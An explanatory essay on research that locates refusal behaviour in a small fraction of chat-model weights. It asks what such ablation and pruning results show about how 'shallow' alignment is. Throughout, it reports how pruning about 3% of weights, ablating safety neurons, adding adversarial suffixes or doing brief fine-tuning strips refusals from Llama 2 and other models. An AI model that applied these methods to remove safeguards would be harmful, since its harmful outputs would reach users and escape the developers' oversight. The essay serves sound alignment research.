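# What locating safety in a language model's weights does and does not show about shallow alignment

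## Refusal training, ablation and the meanings of "shallow"

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Researchers have looked for the parts of these models that refusal depends on, and the parts they find tend to be small. For example, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, traced refusal to about 3% of the weights in one family of chat models. Many people take results like this as a sign that alignment, the training that aims to make a model behave well, is only a thin, "shallow" layer over a model that was already complete. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "shallow" means, and people use the word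 for at least four different claims.

### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token at each position in an enormous amount of text. An optimization procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce its prediction errors. The resulting base model writes fluently and contains a great deal of factual knowledge, but it makes a poor assistant. Millière (2025) recounts in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that the original GPT-3 often responded to a factual question by repeating it or producing variations on it. Base models also have no particular disposition to refuse a dangerous request, and just continue the text.

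Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce good answers to example instructions. Preference training follows. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model generates several responses to each prompt and human raters compare them. A second network learns to predict the raters' preferences, and the developer then trains the model to score well with that network. Direct preference optimization, a common shortcut, skips the second network and trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

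Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer includes such requests in the training prompts and either supplies refusals as example answers or rewards the model for refusing. The resulting refusals are very similar. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta chat model with seven billion weights, and 96.1% of its responses opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

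Experiments on refusal usually report an attack success rate and a utility score. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model did not refuse, according to a scorer. Utility is performance on tasks unrelated to safety, such as multiple-choice science questions.

### Weights, neurons, heads and layers

A weight, or parameter, is one of the adjustable numbers inside the network. Weights are arranged in tables called matrices, and the network computes by multiplying these matrices by lists of numbers called activations, which differ with every prompt. The weights stay fixed once training ends.

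Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. The attention module in turn consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Both modules add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer ℓ as

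$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Removing a component to see what happens makes sense partly because the components' contributions are added together. If we remove one head, the other components still add their contributions, though the later ones may change because they now start from a different total.

Attributing a behaviour to a particular part of a network is called localization, and studies of this kind use some terms inconsistently. "Neuron" normally means a unit inside a layer, and the weights leading into or out of it fill a whole row or column of a matrix, but Wei and colleagues use the word for a single weight. "Safety region" also varies in meaning. It can be any set of weights, neurons, ranks or layers that a study identifies as critical to safe behaviour, which in practice usually means refusal. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter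 Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) found published definitions at four scales: single weights, neurons, runs of consecutive layers, and weights inside small add-on matrices that some developers train in place of the full model. A percentage of "neurons" in one study may therefore have no counterpart in another.

Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers look instead for directions, which are particular combinations of activations across many neurons. Refused and answered requests differ along the refusal direction, and removing it suppresses refusal.

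### Sparse and low-rank changes

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent rows it has: rows that nobody could rebuild by scaling and adding the others. Suppose that some intervention adds one of these two changes to a 3-by-3 matrix of weights:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\2&4&6\\3&6&9\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&0&0\\0&5&0\\0&0&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Matrix A changes all nine weights but has rank one, because its second row is twice the first and its third row is three times the first. Matrix B is sparse, since it changes only three weights, but it has rank three, the highest a 3-by-3 matrix can have. A change can also be both sparse and low-rank. *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a matrix with a single non-zero entry, which is as sparse as a non-zero matrix can be and has rank one.

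In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-one change can be written with 8,192 numbers but can shift every one of the nearly 17 million weights. Wei and colleagues located safety in about 3% of weights and, by a separate method, in about 2.5% of ranks. These percentages measure different things, because removing a hundred ranks out of 4,096 can change every weight in the matrix.

Ordinary training can produce updates that are sparse but high in rank. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, a term they use broadly to include direct preference optimization, and found that it changed only 5% to 30% of the weights. In Tulu 3, a model with eight billion weights, preference optimization left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, yet the update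 matrices had on average 99.8% of the highest possible rank. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports a similar contrast, with 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and typically 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

How many weights "changed" depends partly on how one counts, though. Mukherjee and colleagues treat a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, looked at single training steps and found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero signal to move. About 99% of weights nonetheless came out of the step with the same value, because the model computes in a coarse 16-bit number format and rounding erased the tiny updates. A weight has to move by roughly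 1/256 of its own size before the change registers. So some of the sparsity comes from small learning rates and rounding, and would be there whatever the training was trying to teach. (And in any case, a count of the weights that training changed is not a count of the weights that refusal needs.)

### What removing a part can show

Ablation means removing or neutralizing part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. Researchers can set weights to zero, or they can overwrite activations as the model runs, either with zeros or with their average over some dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning as an activation. Testing billions of weights one at a time is impractical, so researchers first give each weight an importance score, which estimates how much it matters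 to the output on a chosen dataset, and then ablate weights selected using these scores.

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda use toy circuits to show that neither property implies the other. Suppose component C switches on only when A and B are both on. A is necessary, because disabling it switches C off. But A is not sufficient, because if both are disabled, restoring A alone leaves C off. Now suppose C switches on when either A or B is on. Restoring A alone is then enough to switch C on, but disabling A alone has no effect because B is still on. A researcher who ablated A and B one at a time in this second circuit would conclude that neither mattered. Real networks also contain this kind of redundancy.

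Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for refusal. This is a weaker finding than it may sound, because a component can be necessary for refusal just because the model needs it to write sentences. When Wei and colleagues removed only the top-ranked safety component from the weight matrices, one rank out of 4,096, average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 0.58 to 0.38. They had to exclude the parts that ordinary tasks also rely on before they could identify a region specific to safety.

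A component may also carry information about a behaviour without being necessary or sufficient for it. Researchers usually test for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and over half of the probes distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy. But at the same level of utility, removing the most predictive heads broke fewer refusals than removing the weights they had selected using importance scores, so probing was the worse way to isolate safety.

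*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to explain what each kind of evidence supports. A successful probe shows that refusal can be read off a given layer. The layer may still have no effect on refusal, since an earlier layer might be shaping both the activations and the response. An intervention shows that changing part of the model changes refusal on the prompts tested, but it does not establish that the part is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. Barez and colleagues similarly caution that the refusal direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing and still capture only some of the ways the model represents refusal.

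### Four meanings of "shallow"

One of the word's two sources in this debate is the superficial alignment hypothesis of 2023, the claim that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it what format to answer in. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that the hypothesis never had a precise definition. Some supporters cited how few training examples a model needs (a thousand can be enough), others how few parameters have to change, and others prompts that get the result with no training at all. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues propose measuring the length of the shortest program that brings a given model up to a target score. For some tasks, they found that 151 kilobytes was enough. They tested mathematics, translation and following instructions,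 so the result does not directly apply to refusal.

The other route is Qi and colleagues' phrase "shallow safety alignment", in which depth means position in the output. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why common training objectives would have this effect and leave later tokens close to those of the base model. None of this shows how many weights are involved, because a change that appears only in the first five tokens could be spread over the entire network.

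Someone who points to a small safety region and calls alignment shallow might mean any of the following:

- (a) Refusal is cheap to remove.
- (b) Refusal depends on few parameters.
- (c) Refusal draws on little of what the model understands about a request.
- (d) Post-training never changed the model's goals.

Evidence for one of these four is not necessarily evidence for another, so it is worth asking which one each experiment bears on.

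The two meanings of "shallow" that are easiest to confuse are that refusal takes little training to remove and that it depends on only a few weights. Qi and colleagues took Llama-2-7B-Chat through six steps of further training on harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. This shows how little training was needed, but not where in the weights refusal was. Wei and colleagues froze the weights that scored highest for safety and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary, harmless instructions, which is known to erode refusal. With 100 training examples the attack success rate reached 0.94, and it reached the same level when they had frozen nearly half of all the weights. The fine-tuning evidently eroded refusal by changing other weights, so refusal in that model was easy to remove for some reason other than the exposure of a few critical weights. In principle, even a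 behaviour spread over every weight in a matrix could be removed by a single rank-one change.

The claim about understanding concerns what refusal is connected to. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, models have different directions for harmfulness and refusal, and pushing activations along the refusal direction tends to bring out refusals without reversing the model's judgement of whether the request is harmful. A shorter account of the paper adds that a model may refuse a request it registers as harmless. These findings show that a model can refuse without judging a request harmful, but not that refusal is normally disconnected from that judgement. Millière's complaint about shallowness is related but more demanding. He argues that present methods reinforce dispositions to respond safely to particular prompts without giving the model a general capacity to work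 out what to do when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

The claim about goals is the furthest from anything an ablation measures. It assumes that a base model has goals that post-training could leave unchanged, which is contestable; Millière frames alignment in terms of behaviour to avoid taking a position on whether language models have values. A more tractable version is about values in a modest sense, as stable dispositions that show up across many kinds of judgement and choice. Refusing is a single behaviour. If a researcher removes it and the model gives harmful answers, the result looks the same whether post-training changed nothing else or changed a great deal that the removal missed. One proposal is that refusal is a wrapper, a small learned change that redirects a pretrained ability's output and leaves the ability in place. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey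 of 373 studies, accept that localization supports the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular, but not that it shows safety as a whole to be an added filter.

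## The case that sparse safety weights reveal shallow alignment

People who think alignment is shallow usually cite several findings together. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which argues for starting safety training during pretraining, calls post-training alignment "fundamentally shallow" on the grounds that ten adversarial training examples can undo it, safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, a single direction can control refusal, and refusal uses only a small fraction of a model's neurons. *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, an article from Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says more bluntly that refusal "lives in a thin template layer".

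Localization results are appealing evidence for shallow alignment because setting weights to zero, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't teach a model anything new. When a model gives harmful answers after being fine-tuned on harmful examples, a sceptic can reply that the model learned them from the fine-tuning. But if a model loses 1% of its weights and then writes a fluent, harmful answer, it must already have been able to write it. Only refusal was stopping it, and that refusal depended on few weights. If safety training had rebuilt the way the model handles requests, the argument goes, such a small deletion should have left the model either still somewhat cautious or broken.

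### How Wei and colleagues selected the weights

Much of this argument goes back to Wei and colleagues, who studied the versions of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They chose these models because Meta had published the weights and had trained the models extensively for safety. They observed that refusing a request draws on ordinary abilities. To refuse to give five steps for committing fraud, a model has to detect that the request is for a list of steps, classify fraud as illegal, and write a suitable reply. So they looked for the weights that contribute only to safety.

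The researchers computed importance scores from two datasets. For the safety data, they gave the 7B model 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and kept the responses in which it refused. For the utility data, they took ordinary instructions and answers and filtered out anything related to safety. They drew 128 prompt-response pairs from each dataset.

The main score, SNIP, comes from earlier work on shrinking neural networks. It starts from the loss, which is high when the model gives the recorded response a low probability:

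$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(x_{\text{response}} \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$$

The score of the weight in row i and column j of a matrix is

$$I(W_{ij},x)=\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\,\right|$$

The derivative gives the slope of the loss as the weight changes. Setting the weight to zero changes it by its own value, so the weight times the slope estimates how much the loss would change. For example, zeroing a weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 should change the loss by about 0.1, so it scores 0.1. A weight of 0.01 with a much steeper slope of 4 scores only 0.04, because zeroing it changes the weight by just 0.01.

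The estimate is first-order, so it assumes the slope stays constant as the weight goes to zero. It also assumes that only one weight is removed, although the researchers removed more than 200 million at once from the larger model. Because the score uses an absolute value, a weight scores highly whether removing it would make the refusal less or more likely.

Wei and colleagues averaged the scores over the examples in each dataset and ranked the weights within each row of each matrix. They then subtracted one set from the other:

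$$S(p,q)=S^{s}(q)-S^{u}(p)$$

Here $S^{s}(q)$ is the top q% of weights by safety score and $S^{u}(p)$ is the top p% by utility score. The difference contains the weights that rank high for safety but not for utility. With p and q both set to 5, it came to 2.41% of the weights, so about half of the top safety weights were also top utility weights. The well-known 3% figure is the size of this difference. Refusal also uses the shared weights, which the method excludes by design.

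The rank-level version follows the same plan. For each matrix, the researchers used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size, to find the "safety" pieces that contribute most to a layer's output while the model writes refusals. They found the "utility" pieces the same way, using ordinary answers. Then they removed only the part of the safety pieces that was orthogonal to all the utility pieces.

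### What happened when they removed them

The researchers tested each altered model on 100 other AdvBench instructions and counted an attack as successful if the response lacked the usual refusal phrases. They used three conditions. In normal use, the model got the plain instruction and a standard system prompt. In the suffix condition, they appended a string of text optimized to prevent refusals. In the resampling condition, they sampled five random responses to each instruction and counted the attack as successful if any of the five lacked refusal phrases. They measured utility as average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests, on which the intact 7B model scored 0.58.

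| Model and what was removed | Normal use | Suffix | Resampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 7B, 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 7B, six ranks of 4,096 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 13B, 0.93% of weights | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 13B, 2.15% of weights | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Removing between 2% and 3% of the weights raised attack success close to 1 in all three conditions, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. Removing under 1% left most refusals in place in normal use, but the models had almost no resistance to an adversary. The 13B model is a good example because the suffixes had never worked on the intact version.

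The drop in accuracy to 0.51 is larger than it looks, because blind guessing would average about 0.375. Three of the six tests have two options per question, and the others usually have four. The 7B model therefore lost around a third of its advantage over guessing when 2.41% of its weights were removed. The six-rank result is better evidence for the claim that refusal is separable from everything else, because most refusals in normal use disappeared and accuracy did not change.

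Without the subtraction, removing the top safety weights damaged ordinary abilities about as badly as removing the top safety rank did. Refusals disappeared, but accuracy fell to about 0.35, roughly what guessing would give. Wei and colleagues point out that a model in this state can no longer write grammatical text, so it can't write a refusal either.

Another test of the scores was to remove the weights that ranked lowest for safety. In the 7B model, accuracy stayed largely stable and resistance to attack improved slightly, whereas removing a random 10% of weights brought accuracy below 0.5. This is a reason to think that the scores reflect how much the weights matter for safety. In the 13B model, however, removing the weights ranked lowest by one of the two scoring methods reduced resistance to attack.

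Supporters of the thin-layer view can also cite the probing results. In the 7B model, even the least accurate attention head distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with 78% accuracy. Information about harmfulness is therefore available almost everywhere in the model, while few weights matter specifically for refusing. That is roughly what we would expect if pretraining had supplied the understanding and safety training had only linked it to a stock reply.

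The freezing experiment supports this case less clearly, since freezing the critical weights did little to preserve refusal except when there was very little fine-tuning. After training on ten harmless examples, attack success was 0.53 with nothing frozen and 0.34 with 48% of the weights frozen. After fifty examples it was 0.91 in both cases, and freezing two thirds of all the weights only reduced it to 0.85. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. One can read this as further support for the thin-layer view, since so little fine-tuning gets around refusal, but not for the claim that refusal is easy to bypass because it depends on few weights.

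The researchers' conclusions are more modest than many of the claims that cite them. They write that sparsity "may explain the observed brittleness" of safety alignment, and propose using it as a measure of brittleness alongside adversarial testing. They hope that developers will find ways to make safety regions harder to isolate from the rest of the network. In their limitations section, they explain that they studied only the Llama 2 chat family because few strongly aligned models were public, and that models with other training data and methods might behave differently. They do not claim that safety training leaves the underlying model unchanged. The closest they come is citing, in their survey of related work, another group's suggestion that fine-tuning might put a "safety wrapper" around a core model.

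### Safety neurons and safety units

Later studies extended the finding to other models and other kinds of component. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron as a full row or column of a weight matrix, and counts it as a safety neuron if deactivating it changes the layer's output by more than a set threshold for every harmful query in the paper's collection. By this definition, safety neurons make up less than 1% of the parameters. Deactivating about 0.5% of neurons raised average attack success from 4.2% to 87.2% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 19.0% to 82.8% in an 8B Llama 3 model, and from 36.7% to 86.5% in a 7B Mistral model. Deactivating the same number of random neurons added about two or three percentage points.

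This definition can include neurons that the model needs for every request, harmful or not. The evidence that the selected neurons are specific to safety comes from the capability tests, which were a general knowledge exam and a set of school mathematics problems. Average scores fell by one to three points, only slightly more than after the random deactivations.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, which may be the best single result for the thin-layer view. They took base models, which had no refusal training, and trained only the safety neurons on examples of refusal. In the Llama 2 base model, attack success averaged over direct requests and three jailbreak methods fell from 98.8% to 5.3%, and capability scores rose slightly. Ablation alone can show only that some weights are necessary for refusal, but this experiment shows that changing a very small set of weights is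 enough to install refusal in a model that lacked it. Commercial post-training may work differently, since a developer who trains all the weights may change much more than is needed.

The safety neurons also differed by language. Across five languages, including English, Chinese and Thai, the sets for any two typically overlapped by less than 30%. This fits the idea that a model learns separate habits of refusing in each language, without a general disposition behind them.

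Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, trained their own versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, each with about seven billion weights, so that they could compare each model before and after preference training for harmlessness. They selected the 20,000 MLP neurons whose activations differed most between the two versions, which made up 5.7% of the MLP neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. They then had the earlier version write responses while they continually overwrote those neurons' activations with values from the later version. This recovered over 90% of the later version's safety, as scored by a separate model trained to rate harmfulness. Overwriting the activations of the same number of random neurons in the same layers had no effect.

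Chen and colleagues conclude that safety neurons already exist in base models and that alignment makes use of them. That is close to the thin-layer view, but their training method partly determined this result. It multiplies activations by learned factors and leaves all the pretrained weights unchanged, so the original network was bound to survive. They acknowledge that developers often train every weight and that how this affects safety neurons is unknown.

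Their other results suggest that "layer" is the wrong word. The neurons that mattered most for safety overlapped heavily with those that mattered most for helpfulness. When the researchers replaced the activations of the roughly 15,000 shared neurons in a safety-trained model with those from a helpfulness-trained one, the model became more helpful and less safe. The same neurons affected both safety and helpfulness, but with different activations. A method that subtracts utility from safety, like the one Wei and colleagues used, would tend to discard such shared components. Five training runs with different random seeds gave sets of neurons that overlapped by more than 95%, though Li and colleagues did not find comparable stability when they compared safety regions more widely.

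The theory that goes best with these findings is the one in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. It adapts the superficial alignment hypothesis to safety and holds that safety training teaches an otherwise unsafe model to choose between two directions, fulfilling a request or refusing it. This amounts to an implicit yes-or-no classification, and a simple classification plausibly needs only a few components. The paper sorts a model's units into four kinds:

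- Safety critical units matter to safety.
- Utility critical units matter to ordinary tasks.
- Complex units matter to both.
- Redundant units matter to neither.

Freezing a safety-critical portion, about 7.5% of the model, reportedly preserved refusals while the model learned new tasks, a more encouraging result than that of the Llama 2 freezing experiment. Training only redundant units, about 20% of the pretrained model, reportedly gave the model its safety behaviour with little loss of other abilities. If that is right, alignment can be trained into units that contributed little to the pretrained model.

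More recent work has mostly confirmed that small regions matter, though how much they matter varies. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the top 1% of weights by their own importance score. Attack success on one benchmark rose from 15.3% to 59.1% in an 8B Llama 3 model, compared with 15.6% when they added noise to a random 1%. The increase was similar in the 70B version. In a Qwen3 model that divides its work among many "expert" subnetworks, attack success rose only from 3.2% to 24.2%. Noise is a milder intervention than deletion, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they suggest that the clear-cut results on Llama 2 may not carry over to every architecture. For Llama 2 itself, *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) reports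 that altering one region containing just 0.19% of the weights lets about half of harmful prompts through.

Some researchers now take the general finding for granted. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), for example, states that earlier studies "collectively establish" that safety relies on less than 1% of parameters.

### From few weights to a thin layer

Supporters rarely write the whole argument out. Put as numbered steps, it goes something like this:

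1. Removing a few percent of a chat model's weights, or fewer, makes it stop refusing most harmful requests. *(Tested directly.)*
2. The same removal leaves the model's ordinary abilities mostly intact. *(Tested directly, on a limited set of abilities.)*
3. So those weights matter to refusal and to little else. *(Inferred from 1 and 2.)*
4. Refusal is the main thing that alignment added to the model. *(Assumed.)*
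5. With refusal gone, what remains is the model that pretraining produced, with its knowledge and dispositions as they were. *(Assumed in the ablation studies, with partial support from other work.)*
6. Therefore alignment is a thin layer over an unchanged model.

The experiments support premises 1 and 2 well for the models tested. Premise 3 is only as strong as the tests behind premise 2, which consist mainly of multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. Removing a weight could make a model less honest, or worse at advising someone in distress, without changing any of these scores.

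*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tries to strengthen the argument by showing that refusal doesn't depend on reasoning. The researchers disabled the attention heads most important for reasoning, then used probes to test what the model still represented about reasoning problems and safety. Probe accuracy fell for reasoning but held up for safety, and they conclude that current alignment is "largely superficial". However, they also found that the safety task was much easier than the reasoning task even before the heads were disabled. An easy task will often survive damage that ruins a hard one, even if both rely on the same parts of the model. Ruling this out would also require a case where damage ruins safety and spares reasoning. The ablation studies come close, but they measured refusals, not probe accuracy.

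Premise 4 extends the argument from safety to alignment in general. The superficial safety alignment hypothesis doesn't need this premise, because it is a claim about safety training alone. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* offers some evidence on the premise. It isolates the part of alignment that amounts to restyling, meaning shallow changes to how the model selects its final tokens, and compares a model that has only this part with a fully aligned one. Restyling accounted for a large share of alignment, especially in safety and detoxification, but tasks that require reasoning and understanding context relied on deeper changes. So safety may well be the most superficial part of alignment, which would make it a poor sample for judging the rest.

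The conclusion depends most on premise 5, but ablation provides the least evidence about it. The usual source is *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), in which Lee, Bai and colleagues used direct preference optimization to make GPT2-medium less toxic. They found that the training bypassed the abilities learned in pretraining without removing them, and a simple intervention brought the toxic behaviour back. However, GPT2-medium is tiny by current standards, and the training targeted only toxicity. Barez and colleagues cite later work for the broader claim that safety fine-tuning often acts as a wrapper that suppresses abilities. They also describe 6.9B models that resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on text about biological threats because their developers had limited their exposure to dangerous material in pretraining. If a model that never acquired an ability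 is so much harder to corrupt than one that learned to refuse, it is natural to infer that refusal training leaves the ability in place.

Two researchers from the original Llama 2 study have since found evidence that complicates this. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that help a model *produce* harmful answers. They pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, excluding those important for benign tasks. Harmful output dropped sharply, even when a jailbreak had stopped the models from refusing, and most other abilities survived. Pruning separated harmful generation from ordinary ability much less well in base models. When they tracked OLMo-3-7B through its training stages, a separation that did not depend on refusal appeared only with preference optimization.

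Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment reorganizes how a model generates harmful text, so that generating it depends on a smaller and more distinct set of weights. They admit that the effects of alignment are hard to separate from those of further training in general. If they are right, premise 5 is false as stated, because the model beneath the refusals is organized differently from the base model. A weaker version of the premise still holds, because fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples largely restored their harmful output, so much of the underlying knowledge was still there. Orgad and colleagues also describe safety training as building a "refusal gate" in front of capabilities that it does not modify.

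Ulurmak and Kurban's "shallow alignment" hypothesis is similarly cautious. They propose that some kinds of post-training change refusals and response style more readily than they change a model's broader knowledge and reasoning. This is compatible with every experiment described here, and it does not imply that the rest of the model stayed the same.

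## Two other readings of the same experiments

One can accept all of these ablation results and still doubt that alignment is a thin layer, for two reasons. Refusing is a simple behaviour, so it would probably need few weights whatever else training had done to the model. The size and position of the safety region may also depend partly on how researchers search for it. The two doubts are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about further experiments.

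### Refusal as a narrow behaviour

To refuse, a model has to tell harmful requests from other requests, which it can largely do already, and then produce one of a few stock replies. Because this is simple to learn, we would expect training to achieve it with a small change, and a small change is easy to find and remove. Similarly, a hospital can teach a receptionist in five minutes to transfer every call about medication to the pharmacist. The same receptionist may also have spent a year learning to be patient with frightened callers. If the hospital cancels the transfer rule, it undoes the five minutes of teaching, but we learn nothing about how lasting the receptionist's patience is.

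On this reading, it is a mistake to assume that refusal is the main thing alignment added. Post-training also shapes how a model handles uncertainty, criticism and conflicting instructions, and these behaviors need not depend on the weights that produce refusals.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence that models can learn to refuse from very little data. It reports that ten training examples were enough to activate refusal in models that reason in writing before they answer. The models repeated fixed templates from the examples, and when all ten examples were harmful requests, they began to refuse harmless requests too. A behaviour that ten examples can activate probably doesn't need much of the network. But supporters of the thin-layer view can also cite this result, because it fits the idea that safety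 training mostly activates knowledge the model already had.

The complete narrow-behaviour position is hard to find in one place, but several researchers hold part of it. Li and Kim (2024), who proposed the superficial safety alignment hypothesis, share the position's main premise that refusing is a simple classification, but they conclude from it that safety alignment is superficial.

In a forum comment, Andy Arditi, lead author of the 2024 paper that traced refusal to a single direction, compared refusal to "an implicit classifier, sitting in front of the model". A jailbreak tricks the classifier, but the model's ability to write harmful text remains. Arditi calls refusal shallow for this reason and contrasts it with unlearning, which tries to remove the ability itself. Arditi's claim concerns abilities. A model that can write a phishing email may or may not have acquired various dispositions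 about when to deceive people.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, comes closest to the full position, arguing that the ease of removing refusal doesn't tell us what the refusal decision was based on. In OLMo-3-7B, refusal depended mainly on a signal that the request was harmful, and much less on the wider set of moral features that the model used to judge right and wrong. Post-training had built most of the refusal direction from scratch. Fine-tuning had also rotated the moral features by about 40 degrees from their position in the base model, and they stayed close to their new position after the refusal direction was removed. So taking out refusal did not restore the base model's internal geometry. (Whether a rotation like this amounts to a change in values is another matter.)

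Even so, Reblitz-Richardson calls alignment shallow because refusal doesn't use most of what the model understands. The result also varies between model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on moral content about as broadly as moral judgement did, so "narrow" may describe some models' refusals much better than others'.

### The region as a product of the search

An importance score ranks every weight in the model, so there is always a top 5%. The researchers choose that cutoff, the example prompts, and whether to subtract the weights that ordinary tasks use. With other choices, the 3% reported for Llama 2 would have been a different percentage. Without the subtraction, refusal would have looked less separate from the rest of the network.

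Ablation is a partial check on this, because removing random weights does not have the same effect. But it shows only that removing one particular set of weights breaks refusal, and there may be many such sets. Suppose refusal takes five steps in a row, each using different weights in a different part of the network, and removing any one step stops the model from refusing. Five teams with different datasets could each find a different step, confirm it by ablation and report a small safety region. Their experiments would all be sound, but the mechanism would be much larger than any region they reported. Finding a small region is therefore compatible with either a deep or a shallow mechanism.

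Li and colleagues make the most developed case for this reading. They argue that a meaningful safety region should meet three criteria:

- Reliability: changing the region changes how the model responds to safety-related questions.
- Locality: changing it does not affect other abilities.
- Convergent identifiability: different safety datasets lead to the same region.

They thought earlier studies had tested the first two to some extent, but not the third. They found only low to moderate overlap between regions located with different datasets, and concluded that either no well-defined region exists or current methods cannot find it reliably.

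Li and colleagues suggest that the relevant weights might be spread out and vary with the input, that the region might have no precise boundary, or that other neurons might take over when researchers freeze the ones they found. These explanations have different implications for how deep the alignment is. For example, a region with a vague boundary could still be small and superficial. Li and colleagues present their work as a diagnosis of inconsistency in the methods "rather than a negation of their demonstrated effectiveness", so they do not deny that removing these regions breaks refusal.

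Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) hold a narrower version of the position in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found no linear subspace of the weights specific to safety. When they restricted later fine-tuning to the main directions in which alignment had moved the weights, both useful and harmful training became more effective than along random directions. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found six ranks whose removal stopped most refusals in Llama 2 without hurting accuracy. Both results can be right, though neither is about values, because the two groups started from different parts of the weights. Wei and colleagues picked ranks for their contribution to refusals, after excluding what ordinary answers used, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues started from everything alignment had changed.

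The result of a search also depends on how the researchers define the behaviour. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, ranked neurons by their effect on the model's preference for refusal words over agreement words as the first word of its response. Two random halves of their prompts gave sets of 50 neurons with 47 in common, but when they used an entirely different refusal word, the overlap fell to 30%. They regard this as appropriate, because a different word defines a different circuit. That is reasonable, but it also means there may be no single refusal region to find unless researchers specify which refusals they mean.

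The searches seem more likely to pick up something real, whose boundaries the researchers partly draw themselves, than to find only artifacts. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the same block of middle layers, around layers 8 to 11, mattered in both model pairs it examined, but it leaves open whether this holds for other model sizes or training methods. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), another version of Chen and colleagues' paper on safety neurons, reports that those neurons' activations carry more information about whether an output is safe than random neurons' do, and that this information transfers between datasets. Pure artifacts of a dataset should not transfer like this. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly warn against generalizing component identities and layer locations beyond the models tested, and treat the depth of safety as an open measurement question.

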